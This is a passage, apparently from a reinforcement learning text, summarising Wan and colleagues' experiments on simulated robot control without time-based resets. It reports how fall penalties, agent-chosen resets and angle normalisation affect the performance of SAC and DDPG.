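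Wan and colleagues removed the time limits and studied three kinds of task. In the first, the simulator still reset the robot after a fall, with a penalty of 10. On Humanoid, SAC reached a reward rate of 8.0 with about 164 falls per 10,000 steps. When they trained it to count only the rewards before a fall, it earned 6.2 with about one fall. However, SAC could earn a high reward without falling often. In another experiment, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut its falls from 215 to 2, while its reward before penalties stayed at about 7.6.

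In other tasks, the agent had to decide when to reset. In many cases the algorithms did about as well as with automatic resets, but all four did considerably worse on Humanoid. DDPG reset the robot on nearly a third of its steps and earned an average reward of 4.1 per step, less than the 4.6 from random actions with automatic resets.

The hardest tasks had no resets. Wan and colleagues designed them to be weakly communicating, which ruled out robots such as Hopper that can't stand up after a fall. They gave Ant's legs a wider range of movement so that it could recover from flipping over. Even so, on three of the five tasks, none of the algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Adding occasional random resets increased SAC's margin over random actions on Swimmer by almost 1,400%.

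Resets help partly because they free an agent that is stuck. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, DDPG stayed near one bad position for a long time, even though a way out existed. This is the exploration problem from the discussion of regret, and it can arise even in weakly communicating environments.

Resets also keep the agent among familiar states. On Swimmer, the angle of the robot's front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns. The robot's position was familiar, but the network kept receiving unfamiliar values. When Wan and colleagues converted every angle to its equivalent between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, SAC's margin increased by more than 1,000% without resets. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) also investigates why SAC does poorly without resets, using a version with simple reward centering, and looks for ways to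 improve its exploration.

All the algorithms in Wan and colleagues' study use discounting, except for some centered versions with a discount factor of 1. The study leaves open whether algorithms designed for average reward, such as ATRPO and RVI-SAC, have the same difficulties.
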